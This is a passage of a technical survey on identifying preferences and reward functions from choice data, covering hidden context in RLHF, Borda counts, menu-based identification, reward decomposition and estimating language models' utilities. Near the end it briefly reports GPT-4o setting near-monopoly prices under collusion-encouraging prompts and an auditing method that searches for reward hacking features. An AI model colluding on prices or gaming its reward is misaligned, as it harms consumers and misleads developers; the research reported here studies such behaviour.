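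They propose looking for a reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, instead of matching the choice frequencies. If people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, this simple alternative recovers the order of the average rewards, though not their size. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the personas' rewards were not assumed to be symmetric. It would not help in the example of A and B, where the rewards are heavily skewed and most choices favour B.

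The average itself also treats everyone as equally noisy, because the gains of 6 and −1 are in units of each person's own randomness.

### Hidden context and Borda counts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the reward model. This may be the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

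When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each answer's average chance of beating another answer. The following example has two groups of people, and each person always picks the answer with the higher reward under their own reward function.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% of people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
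| Reward for 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average reward | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A majority prefers *a* to each of the other answers, and *a* has the highest average reward. But *b* has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to *c*. Without *c*, *a* would have the highest count. The Borda ranking of *a* and *b* therefore depends on which other answers the developer included.

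Annotators can also exploit this. If the larger group pretended to prefer *c* to *b*, the Borda count of *b* would fall to 0.4 and *a* would win. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that Borda counts also govern direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can always recover even the order of the average rewards from such comparisons. For example, if we multiply the smaller group's rewards by ten, nobody's choices change, but the average reward of *b* rises to 8.6 and *b* becomes the best answer. The order is recoverable in some special cases, such as when hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer.

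Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of scores for each answer to detect hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. With normally distributed scores, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method thus detected that context was missing without using data on which instructions each annotator had.

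On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the method did so 13% of the time when it used the low end of each answer's range of scores, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The ranges are useful as a warning, but they are not a reliable picture of the population because the method treats the scores of two answers as independent, although the same person judges both.

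### Asking the same person again

People may split evenly between two answers because they choose at random, have a lasting disagreement or have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, but that two changes to the questions make it possible to do so.

| Reason for the even split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with herself | People abstain if allowed |
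|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% | Never |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | Always |

Asking people the same question twice shows whether they have lasting disagreements with each other, and letting them abstain shows whether they lack a preference. In the example where 30% gain 6 and 70% lose 1, two different people give different answers 50% of the time, but one person asked twice does so only 28% of the time. If everyone shared the fitted reward difference of −0.05, both figures would be 50%.

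The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her tastes. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, random choice will look like lasting disagreement between people. Asking the question twice also provides little information about how strong the minority's preference is. If the 30% gained 60 instead of 6, a person's two answers would still differ 28% of the time.

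### Three options instead of two

Another remedy is to offer larger menus. Two populations can split evenly on every pair of options yet choose differently from all three. Suppose each person has a fixed ranking of *a*, *b* and *c* and always picks the best option available. In the first population, half the people rank them *a*-*b*-*c* and half *c*-*b*-*a*. In the second, the six possible rankings are equally common. From {*a*, *b*, *c*}, the first population never picks *b*, while the second picks it a third of the time.

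With three options, the choice frequencies from all menus determine the share of every ranking. Anyone who picks *b* from {*b*, *c*} but not from {*a*, *b*, *c*} must have the ranking *a*-*b*-*c*. The share of that ranking is therefore the frequency of *b* in the pair minus its frequency in the full menu. This gives ½ − 0 = ½ in the first population and ½ − ⅓ = ⅙ in the second.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study the same question for language models. They assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, with weights β that vary between people. Each person makes one choice, following the softmax rule. If half the people have weights β and the other half −β, each answer in a pair is chosen half the time whatever β is, so choices between pairs don't determine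 the distribution of weights.

The same problem arises in less symmetrical populations. Suppose the only feature is length, and compare two populations:

- In the first, 70% of people like long answers and 30% dislike them equally strongly.
- In the second, 40% like long answers as strongly as the people in the first population, and 60% don't care about length.

Both populations make the same choices from every pair, because a person who likes length and one who dislikes it choose, on average, like two people who don't care about length. The two populations do choose differently from a menu with a short, a medium and a long answer. If each step in length is worth 2 to those who like it, the first population picks the medium answer 12% of the time and the second picks it 25% of the time.

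Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and others proved in 2012 for the same choice model. With menus of at least three options, the choice frequencies determine the whole distribution of weights if three conditions hold:

- Very large weights are rare enough.
- The features vary continuously around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.

Alternatively, an observer could ask each person about many pairs and estimate each person's weights separately. This requires at least as many different pairs as there are weights, and a realistic reward model has a great many weights.

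The average weight is easier to recover than the distribution, even from pairs. In the length example, both populations have the same average. When two answers are nearly identical, the softmax choice probability is almost linear in the reward difference, so strong preferences count in proportion to their strength. If the rewards in the earlier example shrink a hundredfold, to 0.06 and −0.01, the fitted difference is 0.011, which is the correct average. But people would then pick A only 50.3% of the time, and the observer would need more than 100,000 comparisons to be reasonably sure that this was not an even split. The method also requires the reward to be exactly linear in the features. Without such an assumption, the observer cannot infer the value of very different answers from choices between similar ones.

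Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-option menus on simulated users with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once among phrases that described a character trait. The researchers then inferred the types and trained a language model for each. The table shows how accurately the best model for each personality predicted that personality's choices.

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
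|---|---|---|---|
| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |
| Types inferred from three-option menus | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types inferred from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |

Three-option menus helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theorem predicts, but the results were far worse than when the types were known. The test also favoured the method because the users followed the assumed choice model exactly. In a second experiment, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 questions with two options. The method's separate models had larger reward differences than a single model, but accuracy was about the same.

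### Where larger menus stop helping

With four options and no assumptions about features or noise, even the choice frequencies from every menu may not determine how common each ranking is in the population. In an example of a kind due to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, two different populations, each split evenly between two rankings, produce the same choice frequencies from every menu.

| | Half the people | The other half |
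|---|---|---|
| First population | a-b-c-d | b-a-d-c |
| Second population | a-b-d-c | b-a-c-d |

Each population splits evenly between *a* and *b* on any menu that contains both. If only one of them is on the menu, everyone picks it. Both populations also split evenly on {*c*, *d*}. The two populations therefore have the same choice frequencies on every menu, but they differ in whether the people who like *a* also prefer *c* to *d*, which a developer needs to know to predict one person's choices from her earlier ones.

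Asking the same person about both {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} would settle the question, as would an assumption about how tastes are related. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* cites a uniqueness result by Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu for populations with the single-crossing property. Suppose *a* is longer than *b*, *c* is longer than *d*, and people differ only in how much they like length. Then the people who prefer *a* to *b* must be the same people who prefer *c* to *d*, which rules out the second population.

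Lotteries restore uniqueness without such an assumption, as they did for rankings of menus. Suppose the menu contains the four lotteries that give equal chances of one option from {*a*, *b*} and one from {*c*, *d*}. An expected-utility maximiser picks the lottery that combines her favourite from each pair, so this one choice reveals as much as separate choices from the two pairs. In the first population, half the people pick the lottery over *a* and *c*, and half pick the one over *b* and *d*. In the second, half pick the lottery over *a* and *d*, and half pick the one over *b* and *c*.

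Gul and Pesendorfer proved the general result in *Random Expected Utility* (2006). If everyone maximises expected utility and ties are negligible, the choice frequencies from all menus of lotteries determine how utilities are distributed in the population, with each utility unique up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. Choices from pairs of lotteries are not enough, because a population in which half the people have utility *u* and half have −*u* splits evenly on every pair without ties, whatever *u* is.

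The linear model of Chidambaram and colleagues has the same structure as a model of choice between lotteries, although annotators are not asked to choose between lotteries over answers. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, and their reward is a weighted sum of features. Features that vary continuously take the place of probabilities, which is why their result needs both the linear form and the continuous variation.

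A developer can instead assume that only a few types of people exist. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings: a person picks her first option by the softmax rule, then repeatedly applies the same rule to the options that remain. Zhao, Piech and Xia showed in 2016 that rankings of fewer than 2*k* options can't always identify a mixture of *k* such types. For two types, three options are too few, but four are enough. If we allow some exceptional mixtures to remain unidentified, the number of types that can be recovered grows quickly with the number of options. Rankings of ten options, for example, identify almost every mixture of up to 24 types. These results assume unlimited data, and real datasets may be far too small to separate that many types.

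### When the menus are unknown or depend on the person

The results so far assume that the observer knows which options each person saw. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) drops this assumption and uses only the overall shares of choices. It shows that the populations consistent with the data are those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so a computer can find the range of possible answers.

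Suppose 50% of people choose *a*, 30% choose *b* and 20% choose *c*, and we know only that everyone had at least two options. Nobody picks their least favourite of the three from such a menu, so at most 50% of people rank *a* last, at most 70% rank *b* last and at most 80% rank *c* last. We can't infer anything else about their rankings from these data. For example, people with the rankings *a*-*b*-*c* and *b*-*a*-*c* could both have picked either *a* or *b*, so we can't tell how many people like *a* best.

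Partial knowledge of the menus narrows the range considerably. One of Epstein and Patel's methods lets the observer place most of the weight on a best guess about the menus. If the observer gives 90% weight to the guess that everyone saw all three options, between 44% and 56% of people must like *a* best.

Choice data can misrepresent preferences when people with different tastes see different menus, even if we know which menu each person saw. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* describes a food delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, a pizzeria and an expensive new sushi restaurant from which nobody orders. Half the users prefer the first sushi restaurant and half prefer the pizzeria. The platform shows the new restaurant to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. As a result, 10% of users who see only the two original restaurants order sushi, compared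 with 90% of those who see all three. The new restaurant has no effect on anyone's choice, but the difference makes it look as if it makes the cheaper sushi restaurant more attractive.

The paper proves that any pattern of choices from menus could arise in this way from people with fixed rankings. The data are still informative if we also use how often each menu appears. In the example, each menu goes to half the users. Every user reveals whether she prefers the first sushi restaurant to the pizzeria, and exactly half of all users do. If all users saw all three restaurants, between 45% and 50% would order from the first, because the 5% of users who ordered sushi from the shorter menu might have preferred the new restaurant.

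The same problem can affect reward models. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that developers assign prompts to annotators at random, so annotators' tastes are unrelated to the prompts they see. This is reasonable for paid annotators, but much less so when chatbot users write their own prompts and rate the answers. People who ask for legal advice may have different tastes than people who ask for jokes.

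Data from several markets can remove the remaining uncertainty, provided the platform uses the same rule everywhere and decides whether to show a menu only by what it expects the user to choose from it. Let *g* be the chance that a sushi lover sees the shorter menu and *h* the chance that a pizza lover does. In the original market, 5% of all users see this menu and order sushi, and 45% see it and order pizza. Dividing each share by the chance of seeing the menu gives the true share of each group, and the two must add up to one:

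0.05/g + 0.45/h = 1.

Suppose that in a second market, where sushi is more popular, the two shares are 8% and 18%. Then 0.08/*g* + 0.18/*h* = 1, and the two equations give *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9. Half the users in the first market and 80% in the second therefore prefer sushi. The method needs at least as many markets as menu options, and tastes must differ enough between markets. It fails if the platform uses different rules in different markets, for example because it is running an experiment.

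## Decomposing the reward of an AI system

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent often writes its reward as a sum, such as points for reaching a goal minus penalties for crashing and using fuel. The designer knows the parts, so decomposing the reward means working out how each one affects the agent's behaviour. Someone who sees only the behaviour has to infer the parts from it. Researchers call both tasks reward decomposition, but the second is much harder because many different sets of parts usually fit the same behaviour.

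### Rewards built from known parts

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds a complex agent from simpler subagents, one for each part of the reward. Each subagent learns a Q-value for every action, counting only its own part of the reward. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

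Adding the subagents' Q-values makes sense because, for a fixed policy, the Q-value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their Q-values. This requires every subagent to evaluate the same policy. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole agent reaches an optimal policy if each subagent uses Sarsa, in which it learns from the actions the agent actually takes. With ordinary Q-learning, each subagent calculates its values as if the agent will follow that subagent's own best plan from then on, and the combined behaviour is not optimal.

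Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found this problem in a later method that also learned each part separately (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, 2019). In their grid world, gold is worth 10, and the best treasure is worth 15 and ends the episode. An agent trained with the method reached the square directly below the treasure and then kept walking into the wall.

To simplify their example, suppose the gold is far enough away to be worth 9 after discounting, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. Going up yields 15 for treasure and nothing for gold. After hitting the wall, the agent could still take the treasure, for a discounted 14.85, or go for the gold, for 9. The method adds these two values as if the agent could do both at once, so it values hitting the wall at 23.85, more than the 15 for going up. The same is true at every later step, so the agent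 keeps hitting the wall and gets neither reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component using the action that is best for the total. They prove that each component then converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, at least when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action.

They use these values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Suppose a delivery robot takes route A instead of route B, and A is better by 6 for safety and 3 for time, but worse by 4 for fuel and 1 for wear. Their short explanation first lists the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Safety is enough here, since its 6 exceeds the combined 5 for fuel and wear. The explanation then lists the fewest disadvantages that make those advantages necessary, here only fuel.

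In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended decomposition to a broad class of algorithms that can handle continuous actions, such as how hard to drive each joint of a robot. They also measured each component's influence, which is roughly how far the agent's preferred action would shift without it. A component can add a lot of value but have little influence if it adds about the same amount for every action. In one run of a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence on almost every decision. The penalty for falling had the most influence only when the walker nearly fell into a pit and, later, when it could no longer advance.

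More recently, *TalkToAgent* (2025) automated the first step by having a language model read the code of a reward function, identify its components and rewrite the code to return each one separately. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values footballers' actions as a weighted sum of tactical features. Analysts can change the weights to see how the values shift, but the expected future amount of each feature is still based on how the players actually behaved. Reweighting therefore can't predict how a team with other priorities would play, and the paper treats it only as a sensitivity analysis.

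Reward decomposition is still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the least common way to explain an action is by its expected outcome. It counts 31 works that do this, only ten of them in terms of reward.

These explanations also depend on how the designer splits the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's designer moves four points for taking route A from the safety reward to the fuel reward. The total reward and the robot's behaviour stay the same. But route A is now 2 points better on safety, 3 better on time, equal on fuel and 1 worse on wear, so the short explanation changes from "safety" to "time".

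### Why a sum hides its parts

An observer can't recover the components of an AI system's reward from the total alone. Suppose a language model's reward is the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model can choose among three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
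| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A model that gives the two parts equal weight is indifferent between the answers, and so is a model that gives neither part any weight. Rankings of menus could separate a dieter's utilities because each utility had its own maximum over the menu, but here the model maximises only the sum of the two parts.

An observer who knows the weights can learn more from two models with different weights. Doubling the first weighted total and subtracting the second gives (9, 3, 0), which is three times helpfulness. Doubling the second and subtracting the first gives (0, 6, 9), which is three times harmlessness. Choices determine each total only up to a constant, so the same is true of each part. The observer also has to know how noisy each model's choices are relative to the other's, because the two totals must be in the same units.

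If the weights are unknown, the parts are no longer identifiable. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that we can mix the components with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any total. These three accounts all give the totals (6, 4, 3) and (3, 5, 6):

| Account | Component 1 | Component 2 | First model's weights | Second model's weights |
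|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 3) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| The totals themselves | (6, 4, 3) | (3, 5, 6) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Sum and difference | (3, 3, 3) | (3, −1, −3) | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In the last account, the first component is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect any choice. An observer who sees only choices could drop it and conclude that there is just one component, which raises one model's reward and lowers the other's. The choices in this example don't even determine how many components there are.

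With a single component, mixing is multiplication by a number, which may be negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies annotators who share one reward but differ in how far we can trust them, including some who consistently pick the worse option. Their comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant and a multiplier of either sign. This is because reversing the reward and swapping the honest annotators with the perverse ones leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite planners. Which version training finds depends on how the developer initialises the reward.

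*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as the reward gap multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default tendency. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With no default tendency, the reward gap could be 1 with full attention, or 4 with attention of one quarter. B could even be better by 1, if people have full attention and a default tendency of 2 towards A. The paper proves that more comparisons or a larger reward model can't separate these cases without further assumptions.

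### Assumptions that separate the parts

The most direct remedy is to tie each component to something the observer can measure. If people rate enough varied answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, a decomposition whose components mix the two will not match both sets of ratings. But such ratings are expensive, and raters have to agree on what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses anchors for a related problem. It gives each answer an average reward and a spread, but multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves comparisons unchanged. To set the scale, the method measures how often an answer's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If it exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and a threshold one unit higher 50% of the time, its average is at the higher threshold and its spread is one unit.

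Sparsity is a weaker assumption. If each person cares about only a few components, most ways of mixing the components would make everybody appear to care about all of them. With enough people who care about different combinations, the sparsest explanation is often unique up to scale and relabelling. But it isn't always right. In the example above, the sparsest explanation uses the totals themselves as the components, because each model then needs only one non-zero weight.

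The observer could also assume that the components vary independently across answers. A standard result on separating mixed signals then lets the observer recover them up to scale, sign and order, provided at most one of them is normally distributed. Independence seems a poor assumption for helpfulness and harmlessness, because refusing a dangerous request makes an answer less helpful and more harmless. Assuming only that the components are uncorrelated is not enough, because any rotation of two uncorrelated components with equal variance gives another uncorrelated pair.

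Asking annotators for more than a preference can also help. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert give two courses of action one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Answers A and C above have the same total, but an expert would probably call them incomparable.

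In this model, the two options differ by some amount on each objective, and the probability of each label depends on the sum and spread of those differences. With two objectives, the sum and spread determine both differences, but not which objective each belongs to.

With three or more objectives, the labels are no longer enough to recover the individual objectives. For example, an option that is better by 3 on one of three objectives and equal on the others gets each label with the same probability as an option that is better by 2 on two objectives and worse by 1 on the third. Drago and colleagues prove that, with three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the objectives leave every label's probability unchanged.

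Even with two objectives, the observer has to know how strongly conflict between them affects the expert's labels. Otherwise the data don't determine how far apart the objectives are, and a wrong estimate mixes the objectives instead of only rescaling them. For example, if the observer estimates half the true gap, each recovered objective is three quarters of one true objective plus one quarter of the other. Their sum is still correct, so the observer can find the policy that maximises it.

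### Reward models with several components

Several recent reward models learn components from comparisons and then give each user her own weights. A new user needs to answer only a few questions, because the model has to estimate only her weights.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes combine ten existing reward models, on people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries. The table shows how often the fitted rewards predicted new users' choices.

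| Data | New users | One reward for everyone | Components with personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 1,000 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result is impressive because the method had fewer than four examples per new user on average, but it is not evidence that the components are real. Restricting the weights rules out some mixtures, but the total rewards themselves could still be the components. The restriction would determine the components only if each one had at least one user who cares about nothing else.

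The very diverse simulated users come close to meeting this condition, since each mostly follows one of the ten reward models. A natural check would therefore be whether the fitted components match those models, but the main experiments measure only prediction accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues make training more stable by penalising the squares of users' weights. This limits the scale of the weights, but rotating the components and weights together leaves the penalty unchanged. They trained on 84 users simulated by language models, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as preferring long or short answers. They tested the components on 28 human volunteers. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

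GPT-4 also described each component after seeing its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Some descriptions, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely match attributes used to create the simulated users. These matches are better evidence than accuracy that a model can recover real attributes, although it recovered only some of them.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) extracts rewards from 550,000 comparisons without needing to know who made each one. It represents each answer by the list of numbers that a language model computes from it, subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's, and finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a reward.

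For the smaller of the two reward models, one direction picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, versus 69% for an ordinary reward fitted to the same data. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the reported direction is the best of 100 and some test categories had little more than 80 examples.

A fairer test weights all 100 directions using five examples of the preference in question. Luo and colleagues also ran it with random directions:

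| Rewards | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained reward | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random directions, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best in both cases. But for the smaller model, one set of random directions achieved about 70% of the principal components' improvement over a single reward, although there is no reason to think those directions are people's values. So a flexible set of rewards can predict choices well without matching the motives behind them.

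The main experiments in these three papers also don't test whether the same components reappear when the model is fitted again. Shenfeld and colleagues trained with ten random seeds but compared only performance. Bose and colleagues used 20 random splits of the data to measure how much accuracy varied. Luo and colleagues varied the five examples but kept the directions fixed.

Finding the same components across samples would be some evidence that they are real parts of the system's reward, but not conclusive evidence. Principal component analysis usually finds the same components in large samples, apart from their signs, because it requires them to be orthogonal and orders them by variance. Helpfulness and harmlessness need not be orthogonal or match the directions of greatest variance.

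*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) addresses a different weakness by estimating how uncertain each user's weights are. This helps when a user has answered few questions, but it doesn't show that the components themselves are right.

### An AI that misreads the menu

An AI system can also be the agent whose preferences we want to infer. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines what an AI's recommendations reveal when it may misunderstand which options it was asked to choose from. For example, an AI asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation may recommend one from a political science journal.

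In the model, the AI reads a menu S as another menu, I(S), which may omit some options and include others that aren't available. It then recommends the best option in I(S) according to a fixed ranking without ties. The observer sees what the AI recommends from each menu S, but doesn't see I(S). The only restriction on I is monotonicity, which means that if menu T contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S).

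This is enough to reveal some preferences. Suppose the AI recommends fish from one menu and salad from a larger menu that contains the first. Fish was in its reading of the smaller menu, so by monotonicity fish was also in its reading of the larger one. The AI must therefore rank salad above fish. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations fit the model exactly when preferences revealed in this way never form a cycle. They also show that the observer can infer only these preferences and those that follow from them by transitivity.

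The ranking is therefore not always unique. Suppose an assistant recommends salad whenever it is on the menu and fish otherwise, even when the menu is {burger}. The assistant ranks salad above fish, but burgers could rank first, second or last, because it may never notice them.

A user who likes salad best and burgers least would be happy with this assistant, except when a burger is the only option. But if the assistant actually ranks burgers first, teaching it to read menus correctly would make it recommend burgers whenever they were available.

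A stronger condition, double monotonicity, makes both the ranking and the misreading identifiable. It requires I(T) to contain I(S) if and only if T contains S. Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI satisfying this condition can only relabel options. It may read salad as fish and fish as a burger, but it always makes the same substitutions and never reads two options as the same one.

The observer can learn the substitutions from menus with one option, then the ranking from menus with two. If the AI recommends fish from {salad} and a burger from {fish}, then it treats {salad, fish} as {fish, burger}. If it recommends fish from {salad, fish}, it ranks fish above burgers. The observer can see that the assistant that never notices burgers fails the condition, because that assistant recommends fish from both {fish} and {burger}.

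Always recommending an available option is not enough to reveal a ranking. Without monotonicity, the AI might have overlooked every option except the one it recommended, so its choices would fit any ranking.

Kops and Tsakas's model is still far from describing current language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. They leave random choice to later work. The AI in their model also has only one ranking, so there is no temptation utility to recover.

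### Utilities inferred from language models' choices

Economists have begun to estimate language models' preferences with the methods they use for people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, describe a 2026 study in which Cook and others estimated discounting and inequality aversion from models' choices in job searches and allocation games. The models' behavior was economically interpretable in simple settings, but their preferences changed with how the question was framed and were less stable in complex tasks that unfolded over time.

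Lu and colleagues start from a utility function and train a model to follow it. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on optimal choices in simple games. One version maximises its own payoff, while the other also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

An observer who knows that a model has a utility of the second kind only has to estimate the weight, because the game's payoffs determine both parts. Suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. In the standard version of this utility, with weight κ on the universal rule, a player who expects cooperation values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ. The player cooperates if κ is above one half. If the payoff from defecting against a cooperator is 4, the threshold falls to one third. A model that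 cooperates when this payoff is 4 but defects when it is 5 must have a weight between one third and one half.

This calculation assumes that the model has the same utility in both games, which may be false. Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, but only slightly more than the competitive price when it emphasised competition. The price gap between the two prompts was smaller for the self-interested version and smallest for the moral one. A utility fitted to the original model's prices would therefore depend on the prompt.

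*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, training a language model to imitate written demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) equals its reward plus a potential-based shaping term.

The shaping terms cancel over a complete answer, apart from a constant for the prompt. We can therefore use the model's probabilities to compare the total rewards of different answers, but not to divide an answer's reward between its tokens. If the log-probabilities of an answer's two tokens are −1 and −2, their rewards could be −1 and −2, or 1 and −4. The paper settles the division by choosing a baseline, a normalisation like those economists use.

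*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to audit models trained with human feedback. It fits a separate reward network to reconstruct the objective a model has learned, then searches that network for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. The method may well help developers find faults, but a feature of the fitted network isn't necessarily a component of the model's own objective, because another network with different features could produce the same total reward.

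None of these studies tests whether a language model prefers smaller menus.
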